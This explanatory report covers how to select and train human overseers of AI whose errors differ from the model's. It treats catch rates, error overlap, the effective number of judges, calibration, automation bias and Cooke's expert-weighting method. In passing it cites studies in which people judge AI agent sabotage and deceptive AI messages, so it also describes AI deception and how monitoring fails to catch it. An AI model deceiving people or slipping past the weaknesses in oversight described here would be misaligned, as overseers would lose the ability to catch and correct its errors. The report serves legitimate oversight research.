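# Selecting and training human overseers who do not share AI's errors

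## What does an overseer need besides accuracy?

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. A radiologist does this when correcting an AI-written scan report, as does a programmer who reads an AI agent's code before running it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The overseer is the person who does the narrower job at the core of oversight, which is judging, item by item, whether an output is correct or acceptable.

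*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard, override or reverse an output. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. People also check AI outputs long before deployment. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that human judgements enter every stage of alignment training, the process that shapes how a model behaves.

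The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Part of the reason is that an overseer can improve results only on the items the model gets wrong. An overseer who accepts every wrong answer the model gives prevents no errors, however much they know about everything else.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and hard inputs can cause programs with quite different designs to fail. People and language models may have a further reason to fail together, since models learn largely from text that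 people wrote and can pick up the same misleading habits of thought, but how often this happens needs to be measured.

### Four outcomes for every item

When a person judges whether a model's answer is right, there are four possible outcomes: both are right, only the person is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong. An overall accuracy figure combines these outcomes, which hides most of what matters about an overseer.

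Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 items. Overseer X is right on 850 of them, including 20 of the 100 that the model gets wrong. Overseer Y is right on only 750, but those include 60 that the model gets wrong.

| Outcome | What happens | Overseer X | Overseer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | The person accepts a correct answer | 830 | 690 |
| Only the person right | The person catches an error | 20 | 60 |
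| Only the model right | The person disputes a correct answer | 70 | 210 |
| Both wrong | An error gets through | 80 | 40 |

Two rates summarise the table. The *catch rate* is the share of questions the model gets wrong that the person gets right. It is 20 percent for X and 60 percent for Y. The *false override rate* is the share of questions the model gets right that the person gets wrong. It is 7.8 percent for X (70 of 900) and 23.3 percent for Y (210 of 900). So Y catches three times as many errors as X but also wrongly disputes three times as many correct answers.

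If an overseer's errors were independent of the model's, their catch rate would equal their overall accuracy, because the model's errors would be a random sample of items. X would then catch 85 errors and Y 75. They catch fewer because of *error overlap*, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same items more often than their accuracy alone would predict. If their errors were independent, X and the model would both be wrong on about 15 items, but they are both wrong on 80, more than five times as many. For Y, the numbers are 25 and 40, a ratio of 1.6. Amoei and colleagues, writing about hospitals, suggest as an example that a site should refuse a model if its joint errors with the site's clinicians exceed 1.2 times the independent figure. Y would also exceed that limit while still catching most of the errors, so a low ratio and a useful catch rate are separate requirements.

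Selecting overseers by overall accuracy can favor people who catch few of the model's errors. Overall accuracy equals the model's accuracy times (1 minus the false override rate), plus the model's error rate times the catch rate. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, nine tenths of the score depends on items that need no correction. A person who approves everything without reading it scores 900 out of 1,000, better than X and much better than Y, but catches no errors. The problem grows as models improve. If the model were right 99 percent of the time, Y's 40-point lead in catch rate would add only 0.4 points to Y's overall accuracy, a difference few tests could detect.

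Picking people by catch rate alone fails in the opposite direction, since anyone can reach 100 percent by rejecting everything. A test that counts only caught errors therefore favours blanket suspicion, which is why Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are presenting a test of their own, model checking tasks with signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to human oversight. It treats the overseer as someone who gathers evidence that an answer is wrong and objects once the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the evidence separates wrong answers from right ones:

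d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. X's sensitivity is −0.84 + 1.42 = 0.58, and Y's is 0.25 + 0.73 = 0.98. Y objects more readily than X and is also better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. If a manager urged X to be more suspicious until X caught 60 errors, as Y does, and X's sensitivity stayed the same, X would dispute about 335 correct answers, compared with Y's 210.

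An overseer can catch an error by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, therefore records a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer rejects a wrong answer and names the criterion the answer violated. The same check would make sense for human overseers, though they would have to write down their reasons.

### Settling disagreements

Y's 60 catches are mixed in with 210 mistaken objections, and nothing obvious distinguishes them. If every objection stands, the combined system is exactly as accurate as the person, scoring 850 with X and 750 with Y, both below the model's 900. Accepting every objection is still worthwhile with either overseer when letting one error through does more than 3.5 times as much harm as throwing out one correct answer.

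X and Y have the same break-even point because their objections are equally likely to be right. X is right in 20 of 90 objections and Y in 60 of 270, which is two in nine for both, but Y raises more of them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of items where only the person is right the "opportunity" and the share where only the model is right the "risk". It shows that even a perfect procedure for choosing between the two answers can beat the better judge by no more than the smaller of these shares. Here that limit is 20 items with X and 60 with Y, for a total of 920 or 960 right.

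Suppose a third person rules on each dispute and is right 90 percent of the time. With Y, that person correctly upholds 54 objections and wrongly upholds 21, a net gain of 33 items. With X, the net gain is 11. The third person has to be right on more than seven in nine disputes, about 78 percent, for the arrangement to do more good than harm, and disputed items are probably harder than average. Y also requires 270 rulings, compared with 90 for X.

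When a clinician and a model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to an independent second clinician, because habitually deferring to either party would erode the independence that made the check useful. An automatic rule would take less human time. Shi and colleagues tested many such rules, most of which compare the person's confidence with the model's, on safety-related tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. Even when they took the best-scoring rule in each of 260 set-ups, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of using the better of the two judges throughout.

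### How many judges is a panel really worth?

The obvious remedy for an overseer's errors is to add more overseers, and the law sometimes requires this. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second confirmation adds less when the two people tend to make the same errors.

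A standard formula from survey statistics puts a number on this. If *n* judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging *n* independent judges divides the variance of their error by *n*. When the errors of every pair of judges have correlation *r*, averaging leaves (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance, the same amount that *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges would leave. This equivalent number is *n* when *r* = 0 and one when *r* = 1. Five judges at *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. As *n* grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it, so at *r* = 0.5 even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

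In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies the second, on 1,000 items. Kohli counted an answer as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation of errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on roughly 0.02 percent of such items. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures will have changed. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for labelling products in online shops, where 21 configurations of AI judges with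 a correlation of 0.36 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

The same arithmetic works for a person and a model. If their error rates are p and q, the correlation of their errors is the share of items both get wrong minus pq, all divided by √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). For X that gives (0.080 − 0.015)/0.107, or 0.61, and for Y (0.040 − 0.025)/0.130, or 0.12. X and the model together are equivalent to 1.24 independent judges, and Y and the model to 1.79.

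The formula assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs of judges, an assumption Kohli checked with a second method that gave 2.16. It also ignores how accurate the judges are. Someone who answers by tossing a coin makes errors that correlate with nobody else's, so the formula counts them as a full extra judge even though they add no information. An overseer's independence is therefore useful only if they can also tell right answers from wrong ones.

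### Calibration and the Brier score

Overseers can also say how sure they are. Much of the research on finding good judges scores people on the probabilities they give, including Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts and the large forecasting tournaments.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. If a reviewer marks 50 answers as "80 percent likely to be correct" and 40 of them are correct, the reviewer is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are correct, the reviewer is overconfident.

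The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probabilities someone states and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If they make ten such forecasts and the event happens in eight, their average is 0.16. Saying 50 percent every time gives 0.25 whatever happens.

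Someone can do very well on both measures and still be useless as an overseer. Suppose a person rates each of the 1,000 answers 90 percent likely to be correct without looking at any of them. That person is perfectly calibrated, because 900 of the answers are correct, and has a Brier score of 0.09. This beats the scores of X and Y, which are 0.15 and 0.25 if they state their verdicts with full certainty, but the person has not identified a single error. Shi and colleagues found a similar gap in real confidence scores. Rescaling the scores brought them closer to the observed frequencies overall, but did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A good Brier score is informative about an overseer only when compared with the score such a blanket guess would get on the same items.

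### Selection, training and working conditions

An organisation that wants more overseers like Y can select them, train them, or change working conditions so that ordinary people perform more as Y does. *Selection* changes who gets the job. It requires that people differ in catch rate, that the difference lasts from one batch of items to the next, and that a test can detect it. *Training* changes what a person can do, so it requires a skill that can be taught. Changing *working conditions* affects what people do with the skill they already have. The relevant conditions are how much time they have per item, whether they see the model's answer before or after forming a view, and whether objecting has any downside for them.

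*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures, and it says the design of the work itself is overlooked. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for quickly accepting whatever the AI produces. Such conditions increase *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so someone with Y's abilities may well produce X's results when they have a quota to meet.

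The AI Act touches on all of this in one sentence. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no catch rate and gives an employer no basis for choosing between X and Y, unless the employer reads "competence" as accuracy and so would hire X.

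Telling the three apart also matters for diagnosis. If an overseer misses errors at work but catches similar ones in an unhurried test, better hiring or training will not help. Instructions and penalties mostly change how readily a person objects, so reducing missed errors this way increases false overrides, and vice versa. More time, better evidence, training, or a different overseer can improve sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct output.

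Whichever route an organisation takes, the result can go out of date when the model changes. Y's 60 percent applies only to Y working with one particular model. Amoei and colleagues point out that a model can improve on average and still become a worse partner, if its remaining errors move to the cases where people also go wrong. An update could therefore make Y no more useful an overseer than X, even if Y's own judgement stayed the same.

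## Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Shi and colleagues used real people to measure the same four outcomes as in the fictional example of overseers X and Y. They gave 3,957 items from eight datasets to two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and to 416 online workers. The items resemble oversight work, such as judging whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or whether an AI assistant has just deceived someone. The workers made 35,613 judgements, a third of them without AI help. Three people answered each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

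Without help, the people were right on 62.5 percent of items and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. Only the people were right on 12.7 percent, only Sonnet was right on 15.5 percent, and both were wrong on 22 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13 percent. The people were right on 36.7 percent of the items Sonnet got wrong (their catch rate), compared with the 62.5 percent expected if errors were independent. They were wrong on about 24 percent of the items Sonnet got right (their false override rate). Gemini's results were similar.

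People and models share many errors, though fewer than models share with each other. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. By the effective-number formula, a model plus a human committee is equivalent to about 1.42 independent judges, and the two models together to about 1.25. On seven of the eight datasets, the people also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

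The researchers recruited ordinary online workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and advertised $15 for about an hour. The workers were not chosen for skill at the tasks, so their catch rate of 36.7 percent is a baseline that selection or training might improve on. That rate is also an average over 416 people, so it doesn't show how much better the best of them did than the rest.

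The 12.7 percent also needs caution because it comes from datasets selected to be hard for models. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, and discarded several on which models were right about 96 percent of the time. On the discarded datasets, people could be the only ones right on at most about 4 percent of items, however good they were.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found less to gain from combining people and models. Many of the same researchers ran this earlier study, so it is not a fully independent check. It compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 Prolific workers on 1,886 items, including graduate-level science questions and long reading passages. On the items in the main comparison, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and a majority of the people 49.9 percent. The people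 were right where the model was wrong on 8.9 percent of items, or roughly 29 percent of the model's errors. Xu and colleagues note that experts might do very differently, particularly on the science questions, where most people lack the knowledge to spot a mistake.

### The catch rate depends on the task

Shi and colleagues' results differ greatly between tasks, which their overall figures don't show. The table covers the 3,163 items they held back for testing. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the accuracies they report.

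| Task | People right | Sonnet right | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions (FACTS) | 80% | 81% | 53% | 13% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent (SHADE-Arena) | 61% | 69% | 52% | 35% |
| Refusing unsafe household tasks (SafeAgentBench) | 85% | 78% | 46% | 5% |
| Judging when to treat groups differently (Diff-Aware) | 38% | 84% | 44% | 63% |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 71% | 73% | 40% | 17% |
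| Guessing which reply a user preferred (Attune) | 46% | 53% | 36% | 45% |
| Spotting deceptive messages (Liar's Bench) | 47% | 47% | 28% | 31% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 40% | 49% | 22% | 42% |

On seven of the eight tasks, the catch rate is lower than people's overall accuracy, which is the pattern that overlapping errors produce. The exception is Diff-Aware, where people caught four of Sonnet's nine errors on the test items, but nine errors are far too few to conclude anything.

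The results on household tasks come closest to what an employer would want, because people caught nearly half of Sonnet's errors and rarely disputed a correct answer. When the instructions named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, and Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted.

Liar's Bench is the opposite case. The only question is whether a message is deceptive, so when the person and the model disagree, one of them is right. People disagreed with 28 percent of Sonnet's wrong verdicts and 31 percent of its right ones, so on average their disagreement didn't help identify the wrong verdicts. But a single catch rate for spotting deception would hide differences between groups of items in the dataset. In one group, reports by a trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet called 31 honest messages deceptive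 that people judged correctly, while people made the reverse mistake only twice.

Some of these patterns may reflect the dataset more than the people. On CulturalBench, each question lists several answers to mark true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Exactly one answer is true in 93 percent of the questions, so anyone who noticed this could catch many of Sonnet's errors without knowing the cultures involved.

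### Doctors and forecasters

Researchers have also compared models' errors with those of people who have years of training. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave physicians and language models the same 2,133 written case descriptions. According to Amoei and colleagues' summary, physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other. Shi and colleagues found the same ordering.

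Forecasting studies also report overlap, but their correlations are easy to misread. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors, measured as the stated probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), had an average correlation of 0.77. Every forecaster faces the same outcome, and this alone pushes the correlation up. If 40 percent of the events happened and two people wrote down random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the question and each other, their errors would still correlate at about 0.86.

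A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overstated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people with GPT-5. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 when predicting the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 deserves little weight. Both sets of errors are measured against the same outcomes, which can inflate the correlation. The human forecasts also have a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of answering 50 percent every time, which suggests that something is wrong with the data or the scoring. The 0.22 is more believable, although the shared true values may inflate it too.

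Byun and Wilder also showed why the sign of the correlation matters when a person doesn't know how good a model is. If the model's forecasts track the truth at least a little and its errors correlate negatively with the person's, the person can always gain by giving the model some small weight. If the correlation is positive, this gain is guaranteed only when the model is informative enough, and the person uncertain enough, to make up for their shared errors.

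Of several prompts meant to make GPT-5 err differently from people, only one produced a negative correlation between its errors and people's. That prompt, which asked for contrarian reasoning, moved the correlation on the social science experiments from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own forecasts got worse, and the combined forecast improved only slightly.

### Models share errors with each other

Models often share errors with each other, which weakens the case for using a second model as a cheaper check than a person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42 percent, compared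 with 13 percent by chance.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. If that trend has continued, a second model becomes a weaker check on the first as both improve. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether more accurate models also make errors more similar to people's.

Choosing models from different families helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open models using probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

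Choosing a partner whose errors are less correlated with the first judge's may not reduce the share of false claims that both accept. By the correlation formula given earlier, that share is what independent errors would produce plus an amount proportional to the correlation. A lower correlation shrinks only the second part, and a partner with a higher error rate can raise the first part enough to cancel the gain.

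### Misconceptions in the training text

Models may make some of the same mistakes as people because they learned those mistakes from people. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models of various sizes, all now old, on 3,202 four-option exam questions with data on how many students had chosen each answer. When models saw the options together and answered wrongly, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. When they rated each option separately, the figure was 39 to 44 percent.

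The models may have learned misconceptions from text that people wrote. But exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, so a student and a model could both pick one without having learned the misconception beforehand. The figures are lower when answers are rated separately, which suggests that some of the resemblance comes from how the options look next to each other.

When an overseer and a model both get a question wrong, it matters for oversight whether they choose the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, they at least disagree, and someone may look again, but an overseer who shares the model's belief in a popular misconception approves the answer, and nothing prompts a second look.

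Spiro offers a further hint that models inherit human biases. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters could have consulted a chatbot, the average biases of humans and models across five topic areas had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, both overstated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. But the correlation is based on only five topics, and the technology figure on only 16 questions. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, so the earlier pattern may be due to chance.

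### Items that are hard for everyone

Two judges can also make the same mistakes without learning them from each other. Software engineers encountered this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. With three versions, two can outvote one that fails, but the scheme relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

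Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They used the 27 programs described earlier, which programmers at two universities wrote independently from one specification. The programs still tended to fail together, although Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe each one as extremely reliable.

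Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and its designers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that independence does not hold "for the particular problem that was programmed", in a passage that Jack Ganssle quotes on his engineering blog. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that different origins don't guarantee that two judges are independent.

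Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports renewed interest in the question now that language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce. Versions written by models may share even more errors than the 27 did, because models often make the same mistakes.

Shared difficulty alone can cause a person and a model to make many of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues take this explanation from a 1985 paper by Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose a person and a model each judge 1,000 items. Each has a 60 percent chance of being wrong on each of 100 hard items and a 5 percent chance on each of the other 900. On any given item, whether one is wrong doesn't affect whether the other is. Each makes about 105 errors. If those errors fell on random items, both would be wrong on about 11 items. Instead, both are wrong on about 38, of which 36 are hard. The person is right almost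 90 percent of the time but catches only 64 percent of the model's errors.

The share of items that both get wrong equals the product of their average error rates plus the covariance, across items, between the person's chance of error and the model's. The covariance is positive when items that are harder for people also tend to be harder for the model. It would be negative if people did best where the model did worst, and an overseer's catch rate would then be higher than their overall accuracy. An employer hoping to reduce overlap should therefore look for people whose difficult items differ from the model's.

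Some medical cases are difficult for both physicians and AI. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care diagnoses. There were eight cases that all five systems missed, and in seven of them every physician who answered also missed the diagnosis. Adding any of these physicians to the five systems could therefore have corrected at most one of the eight. Everyone may have missed some cases because the description left out something important or the reference diagnosis was doubtful, and no choice of overseer would fix that. Amoei and colleagues cite a similar result from breast cancer screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

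### People copying the model

Everything so far concerns people who judged alone. People who see a model's work may adopt its mistakes, so their errors can overlap more with the model's even if they would have made quite different ones on their own.

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, and raters did not see the model's confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers for which it had high confidence. Raters could change these answers.

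| Help given | People right overall | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 24% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 11% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, while the catch rate fell by about two fifths in both cases. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would have concluded that Gemini's help was mildly useful.

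The two falls differ in sensitivity (d′), which dropped from about 0.38 to 0.16 with Sonnet's candidates but stayed between 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemini's subtasks. These values are rough, since many items have more than two possible answers. They suggest that Gemini's help mainly made people less willing to object, whereas Sonnet's also made their objections less informative. Part of Sonnet's effect probably comes from the factual questions, where human accuracy dropped by 26 points. The version of Sonnet that gave help had no web search, unlike the version whose answers the study scored.

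Offering several candidates did little to protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. On Liar's Bench, when Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. In one item, a trading agent openly told its manager about an insider tip, so its message was not deceptive. All three people working alone judged it correctly, but all three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, with less confidence on average than those working alone.

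Some of the difference may come from who took part, because Shi and colleagues tested the conditions in separate studies and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. But the drop is large and appears with both kinds of help, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain all of it.

Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, but only on items where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. The gain was 17.4 points on items the model got right and 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. The help therefore did not lower the catch rate here, but it did little to raise it. The test had only 122 items, and a model's second choice may be right more often when the model is unsure than when it is confidently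 wrong.

In the same study, splitting tasks into parts helped with long reading passages and factual searches, but not at all on the three deception datasets. On those, the model tended to break up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never checked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Models can also copy people. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a model gave its diagnosis either before or after a clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48 percent of the time when it went second and 3 percent when it went first. If a model has seen an overseer's opinion, its agreement is weak evidence that the overseer is right.

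### Why automatic routing recovers little

Because people and models make some different mistakes, a program could in principle send each item to whichever is more likely to be right. Perfect choices would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 percent to 78 percent, because only the people were right on 12.7 percent of items. The rules that Shi and colleagues tested for making these choices did not improve accuracy on average. In Xu and colleagues' study, the best rule raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a study of that size.

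Most of these rules rely on the model being less confident when it is wrong. One way to test this is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and measure how often the model was more confident in the right one. Sonnet was more confident in the right answer 73 percent of the time and Gemini 68 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. On the deception tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's confidence did no better than chance.

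A rule that sends people only the answers a model is unsure of will miss the model's confident errors. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times often enough that the rule missed 39 corrections people would have made. Another rule, fitted to past results with Gemini, chose the model over the person every time and so missed all 418 available human corrections. Human confidence was no better a guide, as agreement among the three raters distinguished right from wrong answers 64 percent of the time.

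A rule could instead assign questions by type. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people did well on simple factual lookups and at recognising social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the model was better at long chains of reasoning and at technical threats. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, and had it decide whether a person or the AI should answer each of their own items. The patterns did not carry over to these items. Assigning them this way scored about one point lower than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

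## How does Cooke's method score and weight experts?

Shi and colleagues tried routing rules that decided, item by item, whether to trust a person or a model. Another approach is to test people beforehand on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed a widely used procedure of this kind for questions whose answers nobody can check yet. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains that the procedure is called the Classical Model because its main score resembles a classical test of a statistical hypothesis.

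According to Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, Cooke and two colleagues first proposed the idea in 1988. Cooke set it out in a 1991 book. In an interview with Nane and Hanea, in *Building on Foundations*, he traces the first applications to ESTEC, a technical centre of the European Space Agency. During the 1990s, European and American nuclear authorities applied the method to computer models of reactor accidents, which had many inputs that nobody could measure. By 2008, Cooke and Goossens had gathered data from 45 panels on subjects including volcanoes, dams, bank risk and food poisoning. Colson and Cooke report that the US National Academies recommended the method in 2017 for work on the social cost of carbon. Sahlin (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, notes that the European Food Safety Authority's guidance describes the method as one of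 three main ways to obtain judgements from a group.

### Three numbers for every question

Experts answer target questions, which are the ones the client cares about, and seed questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study of the North American Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe, nine experts answered 13 seed questions about 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially, before the official figures came out. Their 41 target questions included what those figures would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species.

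For each question, the expert gives three numbers, called the 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles. An answer of 40, 50 and 60 means the expert sees a 5 percent chance that the true value is below 40, an even chance that it is below 50, and a 5 percent chance that it is above 60. The three numbers create four bins, and over many questions, 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values should fall into them, respectively.

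To score an expert, analysts count how many true values fell into each bin and compare the observed shares, *s*, with the expected shares, *p*. The comparison uses a quantity called relative information:

I = Σ s ln(s/p)

The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. *I* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. Suppose two experts, A and B, each answer ten seed questions.

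| Where the true value fell | Expected share | A's count | A's s ln(s/p) | B's count | B's s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 3 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 2 | 0.277 |
| Total (I) | | | 0.044 | | 0.531 |

Multiplying *I* by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of questions, gives 0.89 for A and 10.62 for B. If an expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2*NI* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The *statistical accuracy* score is the p-value from this distribution, which is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were right would, by chance, deviate from the expected shares at least as much as the expert did.

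A's score is 0.83 and B's is 0.014. Five of the ten true values fell outside B's 90 percent intervals, when about one should have, a typical pattern of overconfidence. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) points out that A's score is the maximum for ten questions, because a bin cannot hold half a value. A perfect score of 1 needs at least 20 questions.

The score is crude. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert who gives the same answers as someone with the top score, except that four of her medians are exactly right. A true value equal to the median is counted in the bin below it, so her counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and her score drops to 0.39. They advise against reading much into the difference between two scores when both are above roughly 0.05, and add that the chi-square approximation is poor with ten questions. But weights are proportional to these scores,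 so if both experts' answers were equally narrow, she would receive about half the other expert's weight even though her medians were more accurate.

The score also doesn't depend on how far an expert's best guess is from the truth. In a Dutch study of office rents that Cooke and Goossens describe, the equally weighted combination scored poorly because only 4 of 16 true values lay above its medians. Yet its medians were slightly closer to the true values than those of the performance-weighted combination.

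### Rewarding narrow answers

An expert can do fairly well on statistical accuracy by giving very wide intervals. Someone whose intervals contain all ten true values, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55, far more than B. The *information score* therefore rewards experts for concentrating their probability, whether or not they are right.

For each question, analysts take the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and, for a seed question, the true value, then extend it by 10 percent at both ends. They usually compare the expert's distribution with a flat one over this range, or with one that is flat on a logarithmic scale when the answers span several orders of magnitude. With a flat background, the score for one question is

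Σ p ln(p/r)

where *r* is the share of the range that each bin takes up. On a range of 0 to 100, an answer of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. A lopsided answer of 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, because it packs 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17. An expert's information score is the average over questions. Since the range depends on what the other experts said, analysts cannot compare these scores between studies.

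### From scores to weights

Cooke's method weights each expert in proportion to their statistical accuracy times their information score, but gives zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. If A's information score is 0.55 and B's is 1.15, their products are 0.46 and 0.016. Even without a cut-off, A would get about 97 percent of the weight, although A's intervals are twice as wide as B's.

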